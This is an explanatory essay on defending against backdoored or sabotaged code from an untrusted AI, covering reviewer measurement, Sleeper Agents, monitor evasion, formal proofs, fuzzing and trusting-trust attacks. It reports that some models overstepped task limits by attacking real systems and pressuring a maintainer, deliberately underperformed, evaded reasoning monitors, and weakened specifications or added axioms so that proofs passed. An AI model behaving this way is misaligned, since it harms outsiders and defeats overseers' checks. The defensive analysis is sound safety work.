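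Suppose the model makes 200 attempts to plant a flaw. Of these, 150 pass the ordinary tests, 60 of the 150 contain a real flaw, and the reviewer catches 45 of the 60. The reviewer's catch rate is therefore 75%, which is the figure a company needs when choosing a reviewer. The remaining 15 flaws get past both the tests and the reviewer, so the model succeeds in 7.5% of its attempts. A company can use that figure to estimate how often this model would succeed, but it is a lower limit on the model's ability, since a better instruction or more tries might produce better flaws.

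The honest functions should come from the same author as the flawed ones. In one standard collection, people wrote the honest programs and AI models wrote the backdoored ones. Debsarkar and Nahata (2026) found in *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* that a classifier that only counts words separated the two groups better than 20 of 24 AI reviewers, partly because people and models write differently. A reviewer could therefore do well on this collection by recognising the author. Some detectors of coded text similarly do well by recognising machine writing.

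### Checking that the flaw is real

A model that tries to plant a flaw often fails, so researchers can't rely on its claim to have succeeded. Debsarkar and Nahata asked Claude Sonnet 5 for backdoored solutions to programming problems and kept 623, each for a different problem, that passed the ordinary tests. Only 14 gave a different answer from an honest solution on the input meant to trigger the backdoor.

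A different answer isn't always wrong. Suppose a problem's rules exclude empty lists, and the "backdoored" program prints nonsense when given one. That case has no right answer, so the nonsense isn't an error. In the test set of the standard collection, 17 of the 172 programs labelled as backdoored misbehaved only on inputs that the problem excluded. Another seven failed an ordinary test, so about one label in seven was wrong or unusable.

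Wrong labels can make a good reviewer look poor. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of flawed programs and flags 2% of sound ones. If 100 programs are labeled "flawed" but 40 of them are sound, the reviewer will flag 48 of the 60 flawed programs and about one of the 40 sound ones. Its catch rate will appear to be 49%, mostly because it correctly passed the sound programs.

Researchers have to run the program to check a label. They first confirm that the problem allows the trigger input, then compare the program's answer with those of several trusted solutions. After such a check, Debsarkar and Nahata found that an AI reviewer with a 2% false-positive rate caught 78% of older models' backdoors and 61% of a newer model's. This gap is only just larger than chance could explain. It was more than twice as wide before the check, but the check also reduced the number of problems compared.

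The parser needs a stricter standard than these programming problems because strangers choose the documents it reads. Its specification has to define the right response to malformed documents, even if that is just to reject them, rather than assume they won't occur. A tester can then check any suspected flaw against the specification.

### Models that people trained or told to do it

The best-known experiment that gave models an aim through training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Anthropic published in January 2024. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt. One model wrote sound code until the prompt mentioned a later year, and then wrote code with exploitable flaws.

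The researchers then tried to remove this behaviour, but according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), it could survive training on good examples, training on human ratings and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger better. The model then looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor.

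*Sleeper Agents* supports the claim that ordinary safety training might not remove a hidden rule from the untrusted AI. It is not evidence that a model would acquire such a rule by itself, because the researchers trained the rule into the model.

In October 2024, Anthropic introduced a set of evaluations that measured models' ability to commit sabotage. In one, it told models to insert bugs into a codebase without getting caught. Developers now publish some results of this kind in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

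OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. These monitors read the model's reasoning, where Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating. This is a warning for any company that hopes to catch an untrusted model by reading its reasoning. But OpenAI stresses that the findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of Astra's ability to do so.

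Astra could also underperform on purpose without being detected. This is a problem for any test of ability, because a model could plant clumsy flaws during the test and better ones later.

OpenAI's evidence about Astra's inclination to misbehave is more encouraging. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding-agent tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

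### A malicious package on 15 systems

Two incidents in 2026 provide evidence about inclination from outside a simulation, although nobody intended them to. Both happened during tests of hacking skill.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, for the fictional company's computers to install. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

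Anthropic later said it believed that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages in isolated environments to examine them. One of the 15 still leaked its credentials, so the company should keep passwords and keys off any computer on which it tests the parser.

Anthropic at first considered the incident closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's training. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that everything it met was simulated, and had cited the computers' calendar date, 2026, as proof. Anthropic's later assessment was more critical. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly made that judgment about only around 1% of them.

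Anthropic also reran the exercise from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, this time giving it stronger evidence that its target was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Telling the model unambiguously that the computer was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package, although in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so.

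The model stopped its attack in 90% of reruns when it was reminded to stay within the limits of its task immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These numbers may not apply to ordinary programming, since the model was already in the middle of an attack. Still, a company shouldn't expect too much from one line at the top of a long task telling the producer to write honest code.

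The incident is evidence only that a model assigned an attack may harm outsiders while carrying it out, despite signs that they are real. Anthropic found no evidence that the model had any goal beyond the exercise. Such incidents seem rare. Anthropic found four of this severity in a search of about 481 million transcripts, though a model can do this kind of damage only where it has an outside connection.

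### A maintainer who said no

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a similar incident in late July 2026. The institute was testing seven models on hacking challenges. The models had internet access, and the cyber classifiers that normally block dangerous activity were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent based on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

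This refusal shows that a human reviewer can stop a planted flaw even when its author is arguing for it, though a single case can't establish how often reviewers would do so. AISI was not very reassured, and noted that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI hadn't told the agents to deceive anyone or to avoid deception, and it hadn't said how they could use the internet. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 unsanctioned actions, notes that the prompt did name several systems as out of scope. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve without breaking its limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards such behaviour, but agents also behaved this way in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

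Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These rates are hard to interpret because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. The messages were not hidden, so this was not steganography, but it makes it more plausible that a later copy of a producer would find and act on a note the producer left for it.

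### Attacks that nobody asked for, in simulation

An incident shows that a model can do something without being told to, but not how often it would. Researchers can estimate the frequency by recreating the situation in a simulation and running it many times.

Anthropic built a hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

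AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others will install. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The attacks were unrequested, and their targets were outside the scope of the test. They happened after AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. The summary may have made the permitted routes look hopeless.

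Before attacking, Astra often asked for permission and received an automatic message telling it to judge for itself. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

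These results are about the models' inclination to attack, but the percentages also depend on their ability to complete an attack. If Astra and Sol had both tried in 40% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, the completion rates would have been about the same as those AISI measured. But AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the two older models, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

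AISI's result and OpenAI's finding that Astra received half as many serious flags as Sol can both be true, because the settings were very different. A model could improve on everyday programming while getting worse at staying within limits on a hard hacking task. Writing a parser is more like everyday programming, so OpenAI's result is probably the better guide to it. The company could still create some of the same pressure as AISI's test, for example by demanding a speed that no correct parser can reach.

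A model may also notice that it is in a simulation and behave differently than it would in reality. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its results. In Anthropic's simulation, the two newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems. However, Mythos 5 had also stated that its environment was simulated when it was on the real internet.

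A result of zero, like GPT-5.5's, is also less reassuring if it comes from a small number of runs. A model that plants a flaw in 1% of its programs has about a 5% chance of planting none in a test of 300, but it would plant about ten in 1,000 programs for the company. If a model plants flaws only when it sees a trigger, like the models in *Sleeper Agents*, even a million test programs could all be clean because nobody happened to include the trigger.

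## Proving that software meets a specification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, in a form that a computer can check. Such a proof can cover every possible input, while testing can miss a trigger that nobody thought to try. Because a computer can check the proof, the company doesn't have to trust whoever wrote it, so its untrusted AI could in principle write both the parser and the proof.

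### How a computer checks a proof

Verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Somebody then writes the program and a proof, a chain of logical steps showing that the program meets the specification. A separate program, the checker, accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

Finding a proof can take months, but checking one is mechanical. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare a proof to the certificates used in cryptography, because a small trusted checker can verify a proof regardless of whether a person or an AI found it.

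Lean and Rocq, two widely used proof tools, have such a checker, called a kernel. In Dafny and Verus, the author instead adds hints to the code, such as a condition that holds on every pass through a loop, and an automatic solver works out the rest. This is usually easier, but the company has to trust the solver, which is much larger than a kernel.

### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose the company asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be larger than the next. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has nothing out of order.

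The company can exclude that function by also requiring that each value appear as many times in the output as in the input. Requiring only that the same values appear would still allow a function to turn 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3.

A method called insertion sort meets both conditions. It starts with an empty list and takes the input numbers one at a time, placing each before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. The proof has three steps:

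1. The empty list is in order.
2. If the list is in order before an insertion, it is in order afterwards, because every number before the new one is smaller and every number after it is at least as large.
3. Each insertion adds one number from the input and removes nothing, so the finished list contains every number as often as the input did.

This argument holds for lists of any length, but the specification still has gaps. A function that never finishes would meet it, because it never returns a wrong list, so the company must also require the function to finish. If the function sorts customer records by age, it could encode a message in the order of customers who are the same age. Requiring records with the same age to keep their original order prevents this.

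### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula developed proof-carrying code, a way to run a stranger's program safely. The user publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may access only its own memory. The stranger sends a program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The user's computer works out from the program itself what the proof must establish, then checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the program can run without further safety checks.

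Because the user's computer works out what must be proved, the stranger can't substitute an easier statement. If someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits and the computer rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy. But a policy about memory doesn't rule out other flaws. A parser with a backdoor triggered by one malformed date could come with a valid proof that it never touches the wrong memory.

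### Proposals to demand proofs from AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed extending this idea to powerful AI, with hardware that runs code only if it comes with a proof that it meets human requirements. People could accept such a proof even from a system much more intelligent than they are, because a simple checker can verify it.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) described a broader scheme with three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The certificate could be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a strict proof.

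Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, while many of the feared harms depend on physical and biological details that nobody can model or measure accurately enough for such proofs. His objection is strong for a DNA sequence, whose effects depend on the human body, but much weaker for a parser, which only has to turn a file into data.

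### What AI systems have verified

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine AI models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Each model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the error messages between attempts.

| Tool | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
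| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

The models wrote the programs easily but struggled with the proofs. On another test, VERINA, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but produced a complete proof for only 4.9%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

These models are now old, and the tasks were small. Most tasks in the nine-model test needed fewer than 100 lines of code, and programs in some earlier Dafny collections averaged only 19 lines, as *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) points out. AI systems have since verified much larger programs.

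One of these is similar to the company's parser. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a C compression library, into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem covers every compression level and any data smaller than a gigabyte.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts an attempt to break this library, known as lean-zip. An AI agent that hadn't been told about the proofs ran more than 105 million tests and found no memory errors in the library's own code. It did find a crash in the part that reads ZIP archives, which had no proofs. A 156-byte file could cause the crash by claiming to contain several exabytes of data, because the program tried to reserve that much memory. The agent also found a serious memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean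 programs rely on.

In the largest of these software projects, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify all of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its human-written kernel, the core of the system, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof took 102 days and 1.6 million lines of Rocq, about 240 for every line of the kernel. Subscriptions for the AI agents cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers or the researchers' time. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6.

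The researchers still had to type about 160,000 words of instructions. They also designed many of the abstractions themselves, because the agents were bad at it. Several times an agent kept adding lemmas for days without getting closer to a proof, and the researchers had to discard its work and start again with a more precise goal.

### Properties that nobody specified

The main xv6 theorem covers what appears on the screen. If the user types "echo hello world", the system may print "hello world" or one of a list of errors. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, just as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore ran xv6 to confirm that it produces output. Their proof also doesn't rule out data leaking between programs.

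The theorem about lean-zip would be an inadequate specification by itself. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it, though they would compress nothing. The theorem also covers only files that the library compressed, but an attacker can send any file. A company that required only this theorem could receive a decompressor with a backdoor triggered by a file that the compressor never produces.

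A specification that covers only the parser's results also leaves out how long the parser takes and whether it contacts the network. The parser could send a message by pausing longer on some documents. The company can block network access by running the parser in an environment with no network connection, or by using a language that has no network commands. Timing is harder to control. For small pieces of code that handle secrets, such as encryption routines, programmers can prove that the sequence of instructions doesn't depend on the secret, although the hardware may still leak some information.

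A specification can also forbid leaks directly. If it required that the original contents of a blacked-out area have no effect on the output file, there could be no valid proof that Meacham's contest-winning program met the specification.

### Specifications written by the producer

A producer that writes its own specification can make it loose enough to allow a planted flaw, then give a valid proof that the code meets it. Even specifications written in good faith are often too weak. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% badly translated from another language.

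Some models also tried to avoid the proof by adding a command that tells the checker to assume something false, from which any conclusion follows. Others tried to replace the required result with "true", which needs no proof. The researchers blocked both tricks by scanning for such commands and preventing models from changing the specification.

Similar problems arose with xv6, although nobody had told the agents to cheat. Some agents weakened a function's specification to make its proof easier. One changed the kernel and added an axiom (an assumption the checker accepts without proof), which hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. For a time, the crash-recovery theorem was empty because it assumed every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this in its design notes, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

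The company should therefore write the main specification itself and store it where the producer can't change it. It should also have the checker list the axioms that the finished proof uses. The producer can write the specifications of individual functions, because the checker confirms that they fit together and imply the main theorem.

Reading the main specification can still take a lot of work. The statement of the xv6 theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, almost as long as the kernel, and on a standard processor model of about 21,000 lines. Of those definitions, 1,591 lines describe what the screen may show. Most of the others model the machine and its devices, and the company could reuse them to verify other programs.

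The company can test a specification by asking a trusted model to write a useless or harmful program that satisfies it. If the model succeeds, the specification needs another condition. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) proposes related automatic checks for mathematical theorems, including searching for counterexamples and listing axioms.

### Assumptions about hardware and libraries

A proof about a program relies on a model of the machine that runs it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used 77 test cases to compare their model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor, and found 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless. In one of the more serious ones, the model carried out disk requests in the order they arrived, while the emulator sometimes reordered them. The researchers corrected the model and the proofs that depended on it, and also found a bug in the standard processor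 model.

The company can reduce these risks by testing its model against the hardware it will use, and by using few libraries, or ones that already have proofs. It can also have the producer prove properties of the finished binary instead of the source code, as the xv6 project did. Then a compiler error can't invalidate the result.

### Errors in the checker

A flaw in the checker could let a hostile producer prove something false. Lean had several such flaws in the summer of 2026. According to release notes from Lean (2026), the first required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel and didn't affect the recommended way of checking proofs from untrusted authors. A second, fixed six days later, did affect that method, and Lean reports that a malicious program could use the flaw to make the kernel accept any theorem.

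Lean's developers fixed more flaws in August. They credit OpenAI's internal models with helping to find one flaw and with writing working exploits. Another flaw let Lean accept a false proof that nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted.

Lean can accept a false proof even when its kernel is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny false proof of a theorem whose real proof, as formalised by Anthropic, takes 13 million lines of Lean. The false proof used an option that runs compiled code and accepts the result as true. Because of a bug, a function's compiled result contradicted its logical definition, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Listing the proof's axioms would have revealed that it relied on compiled code.

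Running several up-to-date checkers helps, but one proof could exploit different flaws in two of them. Researchers are also trying to prove a checker correct. *Lean4Lean* has done this for parts of a Lean kernel, and the work uncovered one flaw.

The producer could also attack the checking process itself. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* explains that a Lean file can run arbitrary commands while Lean processes it. The company should therefore process the producer's file on an isolated computer, export the proof as plain data with no executable code, and check that data on a clean computer.

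The two practitioners have bet $256 on whether, within a year, an AI-written false proof will pass Lean's checks and go undetected through at least 48 hours of expert attention. One expects this to happen because developers train models by rewarding proofs that Lean accepts, which also rewards finding flaws in Lean. The other also expects AIs to find more flaws, but thinks experts have enough tools for inspecting proofs to spot the false one sooner.

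### Messages in the program and the proof

A valid proof can contain a coded message, because its author can choose the names, the order of the steps and often the whole line of argument. Even at one free bit per line, a proof of 1.6 million lines could carry a 200-kilobyte message. The company can avoid this by discarding the proof after checking it and releasing only the program.

The screener might prefer to keep a sealed copy of the proof inside the isolated system. It could then recheck the proof if someone finds a flaw in a checker, and the producer could adapt the proof when the program changes. The xv6 agents updated their proofs for 26 new versions of the xv6 code, typically in about 35 minutes.

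A program proven to meet its specification can still carry a coded message, because the producer can choose among many programs that meet it. The company can narrow that choice by putting the code into canonical form. It should do this before the producer writes the proof, so that the proof applies to the version the company releases.

### Where proof is practical now

Proof works best for small, stable programs whose task people can state precisely, such as compressors, encryption code and parsers for simple formats. According to a June 2026 presentation from Lean, Amazon uses a verified program to generate the random noise that protects individuals' data in one of its services, and Microsoft is rewriting its core encryption library in Rust and verifying the new code in Lean.

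If the company's file format has a clear grammar, the grammar can be part of the specification. The company could demand a proof that the parser never reads or writes outside its memory, always finishes, accepts exactly the valid documents and extracts the right data from them. This proof would rule out the off-by-one length check and the backdoor for a malformed date. But the company would need someone who can write and review specifications, and judging by the xv6 project, a complex library could take experts months even with AI help.

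Many file formats have no complete grammar, because users expect parsers to open files that break the rules. For these formats, the company could still require proofs that all the code that reads strangers' files is memory-safe and terminates, and require proofs of correct results only for the parts it can specify. Much of what the company wants from software such as a user interface is hard to state precisely, so a proof can cover only a few properties.

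## Testing software and rebuilding it independently

If the company can't get a proof that covers all inputs, it can run the parser and see what it does. Each test covers only one document, so what the tests reveal depends a lot on which documents the company tries.

Random tests are a poor choice for finding a backdoor. Suppose a backdoor opens only when one 64-bit field holds a particular value. The field has 2⁶⁴ possible values (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹), so the probability that a million random tests include that value is about 5 in 10¹⁴. At a million tests a second, the company would need about 290,000 years for an even chance of finding it.

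If a million random documents cause no failures, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million documents of that kind would cause one. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing can't establish the much lower failure rates that life-critical software needs. Even a tiny failure rate on random documents offers little protection against a backdoor, because the attacker can choose a document that triggers it.

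### Fuzzing

A fuzzer generates test inputs automatically and runs the program on them. A coverage-guided fuzzer, such as AFL++, keeps any input that reaches a part of the program earlier inputs missed, makes small random changes to it and tries again. Older fuzzers had to guess all eight bytes of the 64-bit field at once, but newer ones can split the comparison into eight one-byte comparisons. An input with the right first byte passes the first comparison and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and works on the second byte. Finding all eight bytes then takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, provided the fuzzer changes the right bytes.

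A fuzzer can trigger a backdoor without detecting it, because most fuzzers look for crashes and a well-written backdoor doesn't cause one. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that instead monitors system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start another program. The tool fuzzes the program for a minute to collect ordinary inputs, then continues for hours, comparing each new input with the ordinary one that takes the most similar route through the code. It reports a possible backdoor if the two cause different kinds of system call. For example, it can flag a secret password that starts a command shell, because wrong passwords only produce an error message.

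The researchers tested the tool on 17 backdoors, seven of them real. It found the backdoor in 156 of 180 eight-hour runs, after an hour and a half on average. A person had to check about seven suspicious inputs per program, which took two minutes each. In all 24 failed runs, the fuzzer had never generated the trigger. All ten runs that began with standard web requests missed one router's backdoor, but seven of ten runs found it when they began with simple requests aimed at the web address. The company should therefore start its fuzzer with examples of every kind of document the parser accepts.

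This method suits backdoors that act on the computer directly, but a library can also do harm through the answer it returns. If the parser accepts a malformed date and passes it on, it may make the same system calls as it does for a valid date.

### Solving for the trigger

Symbolic execution works out which inputs would reach each part of a program. It treats the input as an unknown, records the conditions along each route through the code, and uses a solver to find a value that satisfies them. Suppose the backdoor opens when `3 * code + 7 == 1000`. A fuzzer may have trouble finding the right code because the number 1,000 never appears in the document, but the solver immediately finds 331. According to *Automatically Assessing Vulnerabilities Discovered by Compositional Analysis* (2018), the technique can work out complex conditions for edge cases where random testing has failed.

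The main obstacle to symbolic execution is the number of routes through a program. Forty independent yes-or-no checks in a row give 2⁴⁰ routes, or about a trillion. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (2016) explains that a loop whose length depends on the input can produce infinitely many. Tools usually stop after a set number of passes through a loop, so they can miss a backdoor that takes more passes to trigger. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) still lists the number of routes among the core challenges, along with solving difficult conditions and modelling the environment a program runs in.

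A cryptographic hash keeps both fuzzers and solvers from finding a trigger. A hash function turns any input into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the string. If the parser stores only the hash of a long random trigger and compares it with the hash of each field, the code doesn't reveal the trigger. *On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs* (2017) reports that symbolic execution tools generally can't handle such programs. Fuzzers do no better, since a nearly correct guess gives a completely different hash. Kokkonis and colleagues similarly left the XZ Utils backdoor out of their test because only someone with the attacker's private key could trigger it.

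### Code that no test reaches

Even when the fuzzer can't pass the hash check, a coverage tool can list the lines that never ran, including those that run only if the check succeeds. A reviewer can investigate these lines without knowing the trigger by changing a copy of the program so that the check always succeeds, then running it in isolation. He should also ask why a parser needs to compare a field with a stored hash.

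Tests also leave some code unexecuted in programs with no malicious code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) prepared careful tests for 224 programming problems and measured how much of the human-written solutions the tests executed. The tests reached 96.7% of lines on average, and some of the remaining lines were irrelevant to the task or unreachable with valid inputs. At that rate, a 5,000-line parser would leave about 165 lines for someone to read, including any code that runs only on invalid documents.

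A line can also run in every test without revealing its flaw:

```c
if (valid(date) || date == special)
```

This line runs for any valid date. Condition coverage, a stricter measure, requires each comparison to have come out both true and false, so it would show that no test had used the special date. Nogueira and colleagues' tests reached 87.6% condition coverage, so a reviewer would have more to check.

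Neither measure would reveal the off-by-one error in the name field's check, `n <= 64`. Names of 10 and 100 bytes make the check true and false respectively, but only a name of exactly 64 bytes exposes the error. Testers should therefore try values at and around every limit. They should also use a sanitizer, which adds memory checks to the program during testing, because writing one zero past the end of the space may have no visible effect.

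### Comparing two parsers

In differential testing, the company runs a second program, written to the same specification, on the same documents and looks for an explanation of any difference between the results. This helps it recognise wrong answers that cause neither a crash nor an unusual system call, but only if the tests include a document that triggers the backdoor.

The company can avoid that search by running both parsers in daily use and rejecting any document on which they disagree. The attacker then has to supply the trigger, and the disagreement exposes the backdoor. This takes more computing and a second parser. An older or slower one might do, as long as it supports the same format and somebody other than the producer wrote it, since the producer could put the same backdoor in both.

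Programmers who work independently can still make the same honest mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the common assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who had no contact with one another, each wrote a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran all 27 versions on a million test cases and found that they failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused some of these critics of misstating it.

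Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the entry test. On a million new cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, their programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

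Ron and colleagues also let every group of three programs vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that multiple versions are useful. But much of the gain came from outvoting a few bad programs, one of which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of the original average. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

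Nogueira and colleagues measured how often programs written by 12 models failed the same tests on ordinary programming problems. If two programs each fail three of ten tests independently, they will share 0.9 failures on average. On average, 65.9% of pairs had significantly more failures in common than would be expected if failures were independent, rising to 71.8% on edge cases. A majority vote among five programs raised the proportion of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have given. Groups of programs from one model got only about a quarter of that gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

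It isn't clear that better models will fix this. In Nogueira and colleagues' tests, stronger models had failures less like those of other models. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which studied multiple-choice questions and a résumé-scoring task, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

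These are all measurements of honest mistakes. An honest programmer is very unlikely to write a backdoor triggered by the same malformed date, so a second parser is a strong defence against that kind of flaw. It is weaker against errors that people and models often make, and a producer that knows this could plant such an error deliberately. The company should choose a second author whose mistakes differ from the producer's, and check this on past work instead of assuming that a different brand of model is enough.

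### From source code to running program

Reviewers usually read source code, but computers run the executable that a compiler makes from it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how the two can differ. He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it made that program accept a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source code would have seen this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes into any new compiler it compiled. He could then restore the original source code, and every compiler built from it with the altered compiler would still carry the backdoor.

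Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described this danger in 1974, in a security evaluation for the US Air Force. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary build tool can carry the same kind of attack.

The company's simplest precaution is to accept only source code from the producer and build the parser with its own tools. That isn't enough if an attacker has already corrupted those tools, or if the company wants the producer to write a compiler.

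Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a check for these cases. It needs the suspect compiler's executable and source code, the source code of its "parent" (the compiler that supposedly built it), and a second compiler that the company trusts. The check has four steps:

1. Rebuild the suspect compiler in the way its makers say they built it. If the result differs from the original, find out why before going on.
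2. Compile the parent's source code with the trusted compiler. This gives a new version of the parent.
3. Use that new version to compile the suspect compiler's source code.
4. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler's executable.

The new parent will usually contain different machine code from the original parent, because a different compiler made it. But both came from the same source code, so they should behave the same way and produce identical output in step 3. If the suspect compiler contains a backdoor that isn't in its source, the two outputs will differ.

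Wheeler proved that, under certain assumptions, a match means the executable corresponds to its source. The build must give the same output every time. The trusted compiler must correctly handle the language the parent compiler is written in, and it must contain nothing malicious that affects this job. The trusted compiler can be slow, and the company can keep it secret, which makes it harder for an attacker to prepare for. Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor.

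He also explains why the results of Knight and Leveson don't undermine the method. Two compilers may well share an ordinary bug, but they are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-copying backdoor by accident. This argument would fail if the producer had written both compilers. The check also can't detect a backdoor that is visible in the source code, so someone still has to review the source.

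### Reproducible builds and pinned dependencies

The fourth step works only if building the same source twice gives identical files. Ordinary builds often differ, for example because they record the time. Reproducible builds remove such differences, so the same source code and build environment always produce the same executable, bit for bit. According to *Lila* (2026), members of the community that makes Debian, a version of Linux, launched a project in 2015 to promote reproducible builds. *Reproducible Builds* (2021), the project's own account, presents them as a way to determine whether an executable corresponds to its source.

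*Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) points out that reproducible builds don't benefit users unless independent verifiers rebuild the software and compare the results, and that very few such verifiers exist. The company can do this for its own parser by having two teams build it on separate computers and compare the files. But if both teams use the same corrupted compiler, they will get the same corrupted parser. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) therefore recommends combining reproducible builds with source audits and bootstrappable builds, which start from a minimal set of existing executables and build the other tools from source.

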